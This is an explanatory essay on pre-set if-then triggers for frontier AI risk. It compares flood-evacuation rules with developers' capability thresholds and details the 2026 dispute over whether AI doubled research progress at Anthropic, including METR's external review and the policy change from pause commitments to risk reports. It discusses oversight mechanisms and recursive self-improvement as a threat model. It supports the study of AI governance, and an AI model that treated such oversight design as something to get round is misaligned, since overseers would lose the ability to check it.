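# Pre-set triggers for AI decisions when the evidence is ambiguous and gradual

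## What a trigger needs and how evidence about AI risk falls short

A pre-set trigger is a rule, written in advance, that a specific action will follow when a specific sign appears. Flood services and armies have long used such rules. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier models, have adopted them too. Their triggers concern severe harms that a future model might make possible, such as practical help with a biological weapon. The companies usually promise to add safeguards or hold a model back once it reaches a named ability. But tests of AI models seldom produce a clear sign. Results are mixed, experts disagree about what they mean, and abilities grow a little with each new model, so the sign named in a rule may never appear in the form its writers expected.

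### Decision points and triggers

Military planners use a related idea called the decision point, the moment when a commander must take up a prepared option or drop it. The US Army's definition, reproduced in Small Wars Journal (2013), is "a point in space and time" at which the commander or staff expects to make a key decision about a course of action. Place matters as much as time, because a plan to stop an enemy column at a bridge is lost once the column has crossed. Until then, the commander can still choose. In *Flattening the Decision Cycle in Tactical Units*, Byerly stresses that a decision point marks when a decision is due, not what the decision should be.

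Bolton and Prescott (2024), in *Commander's Critical Information Requirements*, advise staffs to prepare for these moments by listing the likely decisions first and then asking what information each one needs. In the resulting matrix, a named decision is due *if* intelligence confirms something about the enemy *and* the commander's own forces are in place. The second condition is easy to overlook, but a commander who learns that the enemy has moved cannot respond without a reserve ready. Even when the matrix is complete, Bolton and Prescott leave the timing to the commander's judgment.

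A trigger goes further, because its writers make the choice itself beforehand. It has five parts. The *indicator* is the quantity or event being watched, and the *threshold* is the value or condition of the indicator at which the action is due. The *action* is what happens then, the *decider* is the person or body that has to start it, and the *deadline* is the last moment at which it would still help. A threshold with no fixed action behind it is closer to a decision point than to a trigger, and some AI policies have had this form. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of AI triggers in 2023, noted in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that Google DeepMind's framework of the time named dangerous levels of capability but left the company to choose safeguards case by case.

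### A river that orders an evacuation

The Russian River in northern California floods often, and Sonoma County's *Russian River Flood Plan* (2023) contains a working trigger. When the National Weather Service forecasts a crest of 36 feet or more at the Guerneville Bridge within 36 hours, the county enters its major-flooding phase. It fully opens its emergency operations centre, sets up a command post more than twelve hours before the water reaches the flood stage of 32 feet, and runs evacuations. (The county also runs evacuations for lower crests, with fewer staff.) The director of the centre formally declares each phase, so the forecast does not start a phase automatically. The county code has a separate rule for boats, based on the river's measured level rather than a forecast. The river closes to boats at 32 feet and stays closed until it has fallen to 25. The gap keeps the river from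 opening and closing every few hours when the level hovers around 32 feet.

Deadlines are clearer still in the NSW State Emergency Service's *Hawkesbury-Nepean Valley Flood Emergency Plan* (2026), which covers a valley on the edge of Sydney. The service aims to move whole communities out before floodwater cuts the roads, so the deadline depends on the height of the roads, and the flood may peak much later. The plan lists high uncertainty about how far the water will rise as one ground for evacuating an area completely.

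In AI policy, the same device is called an *if-then commitment*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines if-then commitments as conditional protocols that trigger specific responses when models reach capability thresholds set in advance. Karnofsky's worked example for the Carnegie Endowment has the same five parts as the river rule.

| Part | Russian River | Karnofsky's example |
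|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Forecast crest at the Guerneville Bridge | A model's ability to coach a novice in making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction |
| Threshold | 36 feet or more within 36 hours | A substantial chance that the novice succeeds, for instance above 10 percent |
| Action | Open the emergency centre fully, evacuate | Block users from getting such advice and guard the model against theft, or else pause |
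| Decider | Director of the emergency centre | The developer, or a regulator where law backs the commitment |
| Deadline | Command post open over 12 hours before flood stage | Before the developer deploys or even stores such a model |

The river rule works because four things are true of rivers. First, people can observe the indicator. The United States Geological Survey has run gauges on the Russian River since 1911, and forecasters issue expected heights twice a day. Second, the indicator tracks the danger closely enough that the county lists which streets and shops flood at each half foot, with the town of Guerneville cut off at 44 feet. Third, all parties read it alike, since nobody disputes what 36 feet means. Fourth, the river crosses the threshold at a recognisable moment, while there is still time to act. Floods there usually build within 24 to 48 hours of a storm's start, and the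 county plans on at least a day's notice.

The river is still not perfectly predictable, and the county's planners caution that each storm is different and that their flood model is only a guide. But the river rose past flood stage in 35 of the 64 years covered by the plan's figures, so the county can check its rule against a real flood about every other winter, whereas nobody has a comparable record for an AI catastrophe.

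### Noisy, contested and gradual evidence

Noise is the most familiar defect, since the same reading can occur with danger or with safety. For the weapons example in the table, the Carnegie Endowment primer describes an experiment that would settle the matter, in which determined novices get basic equipment and the AI model, are told to build and release a weapon, and are compared with a group that has no model. Nobody can run this experiment, so developers rely on stand-ins, from laboratory tasks with harmless organisms to sets of biology questions. These err in both directions. A model that fails a test might pass with better prompting, further training or more tools, while a model that passes may be reciting solutions from its training data. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run. This rules out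 a strong argument that the risk is low, but doesn't provide a strong argument that it is high, a condition the company calls the "zone of ambiguity". Noise therefore undermines the assumption that people can observe an indicator that tracks the danger, because the test scores they can observe are not a direct measure of it.

Evidence can also be contested because people who agree on every score may still disagree about where the threshold lies, and better tests would not solve that. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that no single authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds for severe AI risk exists. Companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons differ, as shown by the extracts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly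 help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use such weapons. OpenAI's was meaningful help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's was extra expected harm at severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. A model could cross one of these thresholds but not another, and neither "significantly" nor "meaningful" is defined by a number.

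Pre-set triggers rely on all parties reading the indicator the same way, and in the 2026 dispute over whether AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, they did not. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) warns that such disagreement can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a developer has crossed its own threshold. It also matters who takes the measurement. In Sonoma County, the forecast comes from a federal agency that does not run the evacuation, whereas an AI developer often designs the test, interprets the result and bears the consequences.

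The remaining defect is that the evidence builds slowly. This is a problem when the steps are smaller than the error in the measurement. The Russian River also rises gradually, but its rule works because half a foot is easy to read on a gauge. If each new model does slightly better than the last on tests that are themselves uncertain, no single release stands out as the one that crossed the line, and waiting for one more release always looks reasonable. Better evidence can also come too late. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to resolve its doubts about biological risk, and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Gradual evidence thus breaks the assumption that the crossing comes at a recognisable moment while there is still time to act.

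Developers can partly remedy this by leaving a buffer and acting when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near, much as the county acts on a forecast before the water arrives. A buffer gives developers more time, but the lower threshold is as unclear as the original. Karnofsky concedes in the Carnegie Endowment primer that if-then commitments suit a small number of discrete catastrophes better than risks that build up over many smaller incidents. The US military has met a similar limit. Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a guide for senior headquarters, acknowledges that planning at their level may not yield the precise, predictive decision points that tactical units use. Major decisions there tend to rest on broad assessments of how a campaign is going. The guide still urges commanders to plan for contingencies, because the planning directs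 what the staff collects and analyses.

### Why people fix rules in advance

The main argument for setting triggers in advance, even when the evidence is this poor, is that an AI company will be under more pressure if it waits until the day of the decision. By then it has a finished model that cost a great deal to train, customers who want it and rivals close behind. A year earlier, it has less to lose by writing a cautious rule. Anthropic says it wanted its policy to work as an "internal forcing function", and that the policy led staff to build filters that block dangerous content and to bring in a stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own account of its motives, but it did introduce the safeguards while the evidence was unclear.

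A published rule also helps outsiders hold a company accountable, because they can argue that a release broke the company's word, not only that it was unwise. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly argues that thresholds create accountability and that safety decisions may become more ad hoc without them. But the brief lists how to determine when a threshold has been crossed as an open question, which is a large gap in an argument for accountability.

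Advance rules also let people who disagree about the future agree on the same rules. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects none for decades can both accept that certain protections should be in place if such a model appears. Mengesha and colleagues see this as an advantage for planning, because the commitment fixes who acts and how without requiring anyone to predict when. A company can then work backwards from the commitment and start early on protections that take years to build.

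One objection to triggers is that they require guessing which dangers will matter, and Karnofsky accepts that today's commitments may come to look ill-conceived or irrelevant. Another is that a company can rewrite its own rule. Karnofsky suggests an escape clause for when a rival without such limits is about to build a more capable model. So a voluntary trigger binds a company only to the extent that the company would suffer for breaking or changing it.

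### From one company's policy to law

METR introduced the concept in 2023, with Karnofsky's help, and Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies. Nine contained capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development, so not all of the policies had the full if-then form.

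Lawmakers then adopted part of the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, including how they define and assess their thresholds. The law lets developers choose those thresholds, so it can punish a company for ignoring its threshold but does little about a vague one. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act asks signatories for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic says its own policy helped inform New York's RAISE Act, among other laws. In February 2026, soon after these rules were written, Anthropic restructured that policy, which had started the movement. It had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

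Four responses to this problem have been proposed. One is to replace fixed thresholds with developers' judgment, exercised through regular risk reports, public goals and outside review. Another is to keep the thresholds but treat them as crossed, and apply the safeguards, unless the developer can show that the model falls short of them. A third is for governments and companies to act before the evidence is clear, at the risk of taking measures that may turn out to be unnecessary or badly aimed. The fourth is to wait until the evidence is clear, at the risk of acting too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma".

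## A threshold in dispute: doubled AI progress at Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and METR both tried to determine whether AI had doubled the pace of AI progress inside Anthropic, because the company had made this one of its thresholds. They had far better data than outsiders usually get, but some measurements were above the threshold and others were below it.

### The clause

The threshold appears in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8. It concerns AI that can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI itself. For now the company tests for this ability only in AI research and development (R&D), because that field is easier to assess than the others and faster AI progress would bring the other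 dangers covered by the policy sooner.

Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also consider it met if there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably stems from automated research. The 2026 dispute was about acceleration, for which the policy sets two conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It has to compare that rate with two baselines, a baseline being the state against which people measure change. One is the rate it would expect without significant AI help. The other is the fastest rate it has seen without such help, sustained over at least three model generations.
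- It must be "plausible" that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

In the policy, "double" means as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. In its example, a developer in a normal year trains with three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9, or 81, so a developer progressing at double the rate gains 81-fold in a single year, not 18-fold.

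The policy warns that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. In the example, if computing power still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain. That equals three normal years of algorithmic progress in one, so researchers would have to speed up by much more than a factor of two.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had no threshold for AI research. In October 2024 the company added one for AI that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split this into two levels, one for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher and one for AI that could dramatically accelerate the rate of "effective scaling", the combined gain from computing power and algorithms. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised how it would judge the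 R&D threshold on April 2. According to the change log, the April update was mostly clarification, but the revision of this threshold involved "some substantive changes".

The July revision settled how to treat a case in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose ideas are getting harder to find, so that progress without AI would have fallen to half its old rate, and AI help restores the old rate. Progress is then double what the company would otherwise expect, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the two forces might go on cancelling each other out. The comparison with the fastest past rate excludes such cases. According to the change log, Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems at an increasing pace, and has found this difficult to pin down.

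This is a coherent reason, but it narrows the threshold. A company whose models do most of its research can stay below the threshold indefinitely if its progress is steady. The new wording also took effect only a week before July 15, the date of the models that METR later judged against it. That timing is a reason to suspect a motivated change, but it doesn't establish one.

### The February report and the staff survey

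Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In the February report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence: Anthropic's own tests of AI research ability, its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the models.

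In May, METR published a review that accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the argument for it. METR criticized the survey most, which it thought had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and a poor framing. Its own earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a no. More fundamentally, the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

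If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It urged Anthropic to run larger surveys and to report indicators that would give earlier warning.

### Two versions of the August report

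The next Risk Report came out in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of acceleration in its models' ability to automate R&D, but was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic also disclosed that it did not plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products, and the company's clearest tests no longer registered gains in ability. This left the pace of progress as the indicator to watch, although it is harder to measure than a test score.

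The public version of the report acknowledged that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it "plausible" that the true overall figure was above 2. The public sentence reported the central estimate fairly but left out the uncertainty, which readers need to know more than the estimate when the estimate is that close to a threshold.

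METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to come while the risk is still low. According to Brinsa, METR also worked through the private report's figures and found that one leading indicator put the acceleration at 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The 0.03 difference is far smaller than the error in any existing measure of AI progress.

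### Eleven weeks inside the company

On the same day, METR released a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them. Anthropic could decline individual requests.

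METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers speed up. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be so, but METR also cautions that much of what it saw could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

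The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions that turn test results into points on a scale. If a point near the top of the scale represents less real improvement than a point lower down, models can gain points faster without improving faster. When METR varied its analysis choices, including its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

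Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models, which would make the rivals' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's pace. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper. The policy requires a comparison with the *fastest* sustained rate of the past, but METR's baseline was a whole period that included the slow stretch.

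Another uncertainty is whether progress sped up or jumped once. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models make this view much harder to maintain, and adding the latest of them raised Anthropic's earlier published estimate of about 1.7 to METR's 1.9. Both may have happened. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), an informal analysis by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, redraws METR's chart as one jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, and finds that this matches the data quite well. The same data can therefore support both a year of nearly doubled progress and a continuing rate well below double.

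| Estimate | Pace compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's central estimate, private August report | Just under 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in that report | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay's redrawn trend, after a single jump | 1.63 |
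| Overall judgment of most of METR's team | About 2 |

METR's overall judgment drew on the redacted evidence as well as the index. It applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results people can grade clearly, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. The news coverage left out much of this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier.

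*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up but now tried far more ideas with AI, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

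### Three verdicts from one interval

The best estimate, 1.9, is below the threshold of 2, but the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 neither rules out a crossing nor proves one. All three conclusions are correct, and which of them should decide the matter depends on which side has the burden of proof when the results are unclear.

For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling, but the policy specifies no level of confidence. Anthropic need only find it "plausible" that automation was substantially responsible. The drafters used that word for the cause and could have used it for the doubling too, so it would be a stretch to say that the "not ruled out" verdict triggers the threshold. But the policy doesn't require proof either, because people routinely expect things they cannot prove. The most natural reading is that a doubling has to be more likely than not.

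On that reading, the October measurements leave the "observe" part unsettled. The index is slightly below 2, METR's staff judged the pace to be around 2, and the error is many times larger than the index's distance from 2. A crossing is harder to show against the first baseline, the progress the company would have made without AI. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the company would have progressed at about 1.18 times its old rate without AI, and its actual pace was about 1.6 times that. The 80 percent is a guess and the arithmetic is rough, but the example shows that a doubling against the past need not be a doubling against this baseline.

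The word "expect" strengthens the case that the threshold was crossed. If it covers the near future, a pace close to double and still rising is enough, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. So by October, Anthropic had good grounds to expect a doubling, whether or not it had observed one. The same argument applies somewhat less strongly to August, when the company's central estimate was just under 2.

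The answer would have been simpler under an earlier version of the policy, which from October 2024 required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from a threshold. Nobody could have made that case with an estimate of 1.9 and an interval reaching 2.8, so uncertainty alone would have led to stronger safeguards.

### The filings and what followed

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded the next day that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she reasoned that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast as in the preceding period, and that AI was probably responsible for the large majority of the continuing speed-up. As she summarizes it, the clause compares progress with the fastest sustained rate of the past,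 so the rougher comparison with the expected rate is not evidence against her conclusion.

Cotra also estimated how much AI must be helping researchers if the doubling is real. Computing power did not grow any faster, so algorithms would have had to improve at about two to three times their old rate. Improving them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. She assumed that the two matter about equally and used a simple formula in which output depends on the square root of each. With the same computing power, researchers then need four times the labour to double their output and nine times to triple it. Each further improvement is also harder to find, so she estimated that AI must by now be speeding up researchers' labour around tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

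Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12-fold speed-up that staff reported. But agreement between a simple model and a loose poll is only weak evidence that either is right. Anyone who doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers ten times faster also has a reason to doubt that overall progress has doubled.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires a registration document called an S-1. In the version that Cotra quotes, from the same week, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, in an amended S-1, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models, so it never had to decide whether 1.9 was close enough to 2. The announcement came about three months after the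 public report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, and five days after METR called a crossing plausible.

Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop, because its policy requires it to delay development in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model as capable as its own. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors that have or will soon have such a model have contained the risk, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. If competitors are close behind and their safeguards are poor or unknown, neither rule applies, and Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

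The firmest consequence of crossing the R&D threshold is outside review. Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed it, any Risk Report that covers the model and has significant redactions must go to at least one independent reviewer in almost unredacted form, and the reviewer's findings must be public. METR had already done much of this for the R&D section of the August report, so the rule made mandatory what Anthropic had begun voluntarily.

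The policy also lists what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold, including ambitious security projects, records of all critical AI development work, and systematic checks on its models' behaviour. Many of these plans come from its safety roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a separate plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, but that plan predates the declaration, so the crossing did not cause it. In the terms of the river rule, Anthropic's threshold has an indicator and a decider, but for a company in a close race the required action is mainly to let outsiders check its reports. This made it much easier for the company to declare a crossing on expectation alone than if the rules had required it to pause.

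## Replace fixed thresholds with judgment, or treat doubt as a crossing

The November declaration had few consequences for Anthropic because the company had already withdrawn its main promise in February 2026, which was to hold a model back if the safeguards for its level of ability were not ready. Since then, it has relied mostly on its own published judgment of the risk. The rival approach keeps the threshold but treats a model as above it until the developer shows that it is below. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all used some form of this approach for biological weapons in 2025.

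### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, it hoped thresholds would persuade others as well as restrain itself. If a model became able to help make biological weapons from start to finish, Anthropic planned to add safeguards and then use its evidence to press governments and other companies to act. It needed their help because it expected the safeguards for later, more dangerous models to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. It left these largely undefined and hoped governments would see the danger by the time anyone needed the safeguards.

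Biology was the first real test of this plan, and the evidence left Anthropic in the zone of ambiguity. High scores on quick tests were not conclusive, because a model may answer questions about a laboratory procedure without being able to guide a beginner through it. A laboratory trial might have settled the question, but newer models made it out of date.

Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but it had no strong case to put to anyone else. "We cannot rule it out" may be a good reason for a company to filter its own model's answers, but it gives a legislator or a rival much less reason to accept an expensive restriction.

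American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the safeguards for the next levels looked unachievable for a company acting alone. Anthropic cites RAND, a research organisation that grades defences against the theft of AI models. RAND judges that its top grade, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining its higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

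Ambiguous evidence alone did not make the old policy unworkable. Anthropic put its biology safeguards in place while the evidence was unclear, at what it calls reasonable cost. The difficulty comes when the evidence is unclear and the policy requires something that would stop the company for years while its rivals carry on.

A fixed trigger can also distort the evidence it depends on. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, describes this as one of the company's justifications for rewriting its policy. Declaring that a higher threshold had been crossed could have forced a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The company can be more candid if no penalty follows automatically. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite after joining Anthropic, also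 argues that nobody yet knows enough to choose binding commitments wisely. A company might then have to keep a promise that makes nobody safer.

Anthropic's own record gives this argument some support. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), by October 2024 the company had already stopped naming its tests in advance. Its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and fixed tests could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. A developer that could not choose the right test a year ahead was unlikely to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

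### Reports, goals and conditional promises

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are meant to prevent its models from helping with known chemical and biological weapons. For the industry, it recommends that developers of more dangerous models make a "strong argument" that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic treats this as a goal but does not promise to meet it alone.

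The new system centres on Risk Reports. In each one, Anthropic must describe how its models could cause a catastrophe, what they can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It must discuss whether it has crossed a threshold and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make that model's contribution look small. A report has an advantage over a yes-or-no threshold because it can include an uncertain answer, such as "probably just below double, possibly above".

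The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out something important.

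A second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals with dates, and Anthropic grades its progress in public. One goal is to build an internal team that finds more ways around the safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. By April 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had marked two goals as complete. It had selected and begun two ambitious security projects, and it had written an internal report on data retention. Both are easy to verify, which is better than arguing over what "significantly help" means. But the roadmap doesn't tie its dates to what the models can do, so it would not hold back a dangerous model that arrived before the security projects were finished.

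The rules for outside review are stricter than a company usually accepts. Reviewers need relevant expertise and cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. The Trust approves the choice of reviewer, and since April 2026 it has also been able to demand a review. Reviewers may publish their disagreements with the company, including those about its redactions, but they cannot block a release.

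The remaining promises depend on competitors. Besides the two situations in which Anthropic would delay development, the policy says that if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, though it will not necessarily delay anything. Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not keep up. Now it begins from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

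### Who decides that an argument is strong

Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now offers "no commitments, only statements of intent". He thinks the company was right to say so openly rather than break the old promise later, but he still wants people to hold it to account. In his view, anger at broken promises was what enforced them, and the company has now treated that anger as a reason not to make them. He recalls that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once rebuked a critic by insisting that the conditions for a pause were "very clear".

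The old promise always had an escape clause, though. Williams and Freund note that in 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", and that the second version broadened it to any case where a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. They worry less than other critics about losing the pause, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever carry it out.

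In a follow-up post on the details, Mowshowitz criticizes the "strong argument" standard because Anthropic both makes the argument and decides whether it is good. He argues that a company that badly wants to release a model can always persuade itself, and that even readers who trust Anthropic may not want OpenAI, Meta or xAI to judge their own arguments. He also objects that the policy has no check that a model must pass before release. A Risk Report may come out months before or after the model that matters, although Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

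Williams and Freund share part of this worry and write that Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework". They expect the public to react more strongly to a company breaking a pledge to pause than to a report that admits unacceptable risk. They still view the change positively overall, because they consider dropping the pledge and explaining why the best of Anthropic's three options. Pausing would have meant falling behind, and keeping the pledge but invoking the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. But they wanted more firm promises that would burden the company little, such as minimum spending on the roadmap goals or board approval for models above a certain ability.

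Anthropic replies that acting alone would not make the world safer. If one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its place in safety research. Mowshowitz quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". In its policy, Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen, but calls it likely enough to prepare for.

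The reply is a serious argument against promising to pause, but a weak one for letting the company judge its own case, because an outside judge would not give rivals the same advantage. Anthropic partly accepts this. Its policy says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. Anthropic did not require wider review in the meantime because no well-established organisations did such work. METR's reviews in 2026 have weakened that excuse and shown why the work matters. After reading the private August report, METR pointed out an uncertainty about doubled progress that the public version had left out.

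Mowshowitz also warns that a government able to reject any developer's argument would hold an arbitrary veto over releases and could use it as leverage for unrelated ends. If developers should not judge themselves, they need an outside referee, and none yet exists. A trigger with a fixed meaning is attractive partly because it leaves less for a referee to decide.

### Over the line until shown to be under it

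A developer can keep a fixed rule without requiring clear evidence of danger by reversing the burden of proof. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in October 2024, the stricter safeguards applied to any model that had crossed a threshold or that the company had not yet cleared.

The best argument for treating doubt as a crossing is that it gives developers a reason to test well. Under an ordinary threshold, a developer that runs poor tests finds no crossing and carries on. If doubt counts as a crossing, the same developer has to install safeguards because it can't show that its model is below the threshold. It makes sense to put this burden on the developer, which has the model, the data and the money to do the testing.

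Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under the stricter safeguards, which it had started preparing earlier. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but the company expected that a successor soon might. When Opus 4 came out in May 2025, Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether the model required them, but it had ruled out the need for the level above.

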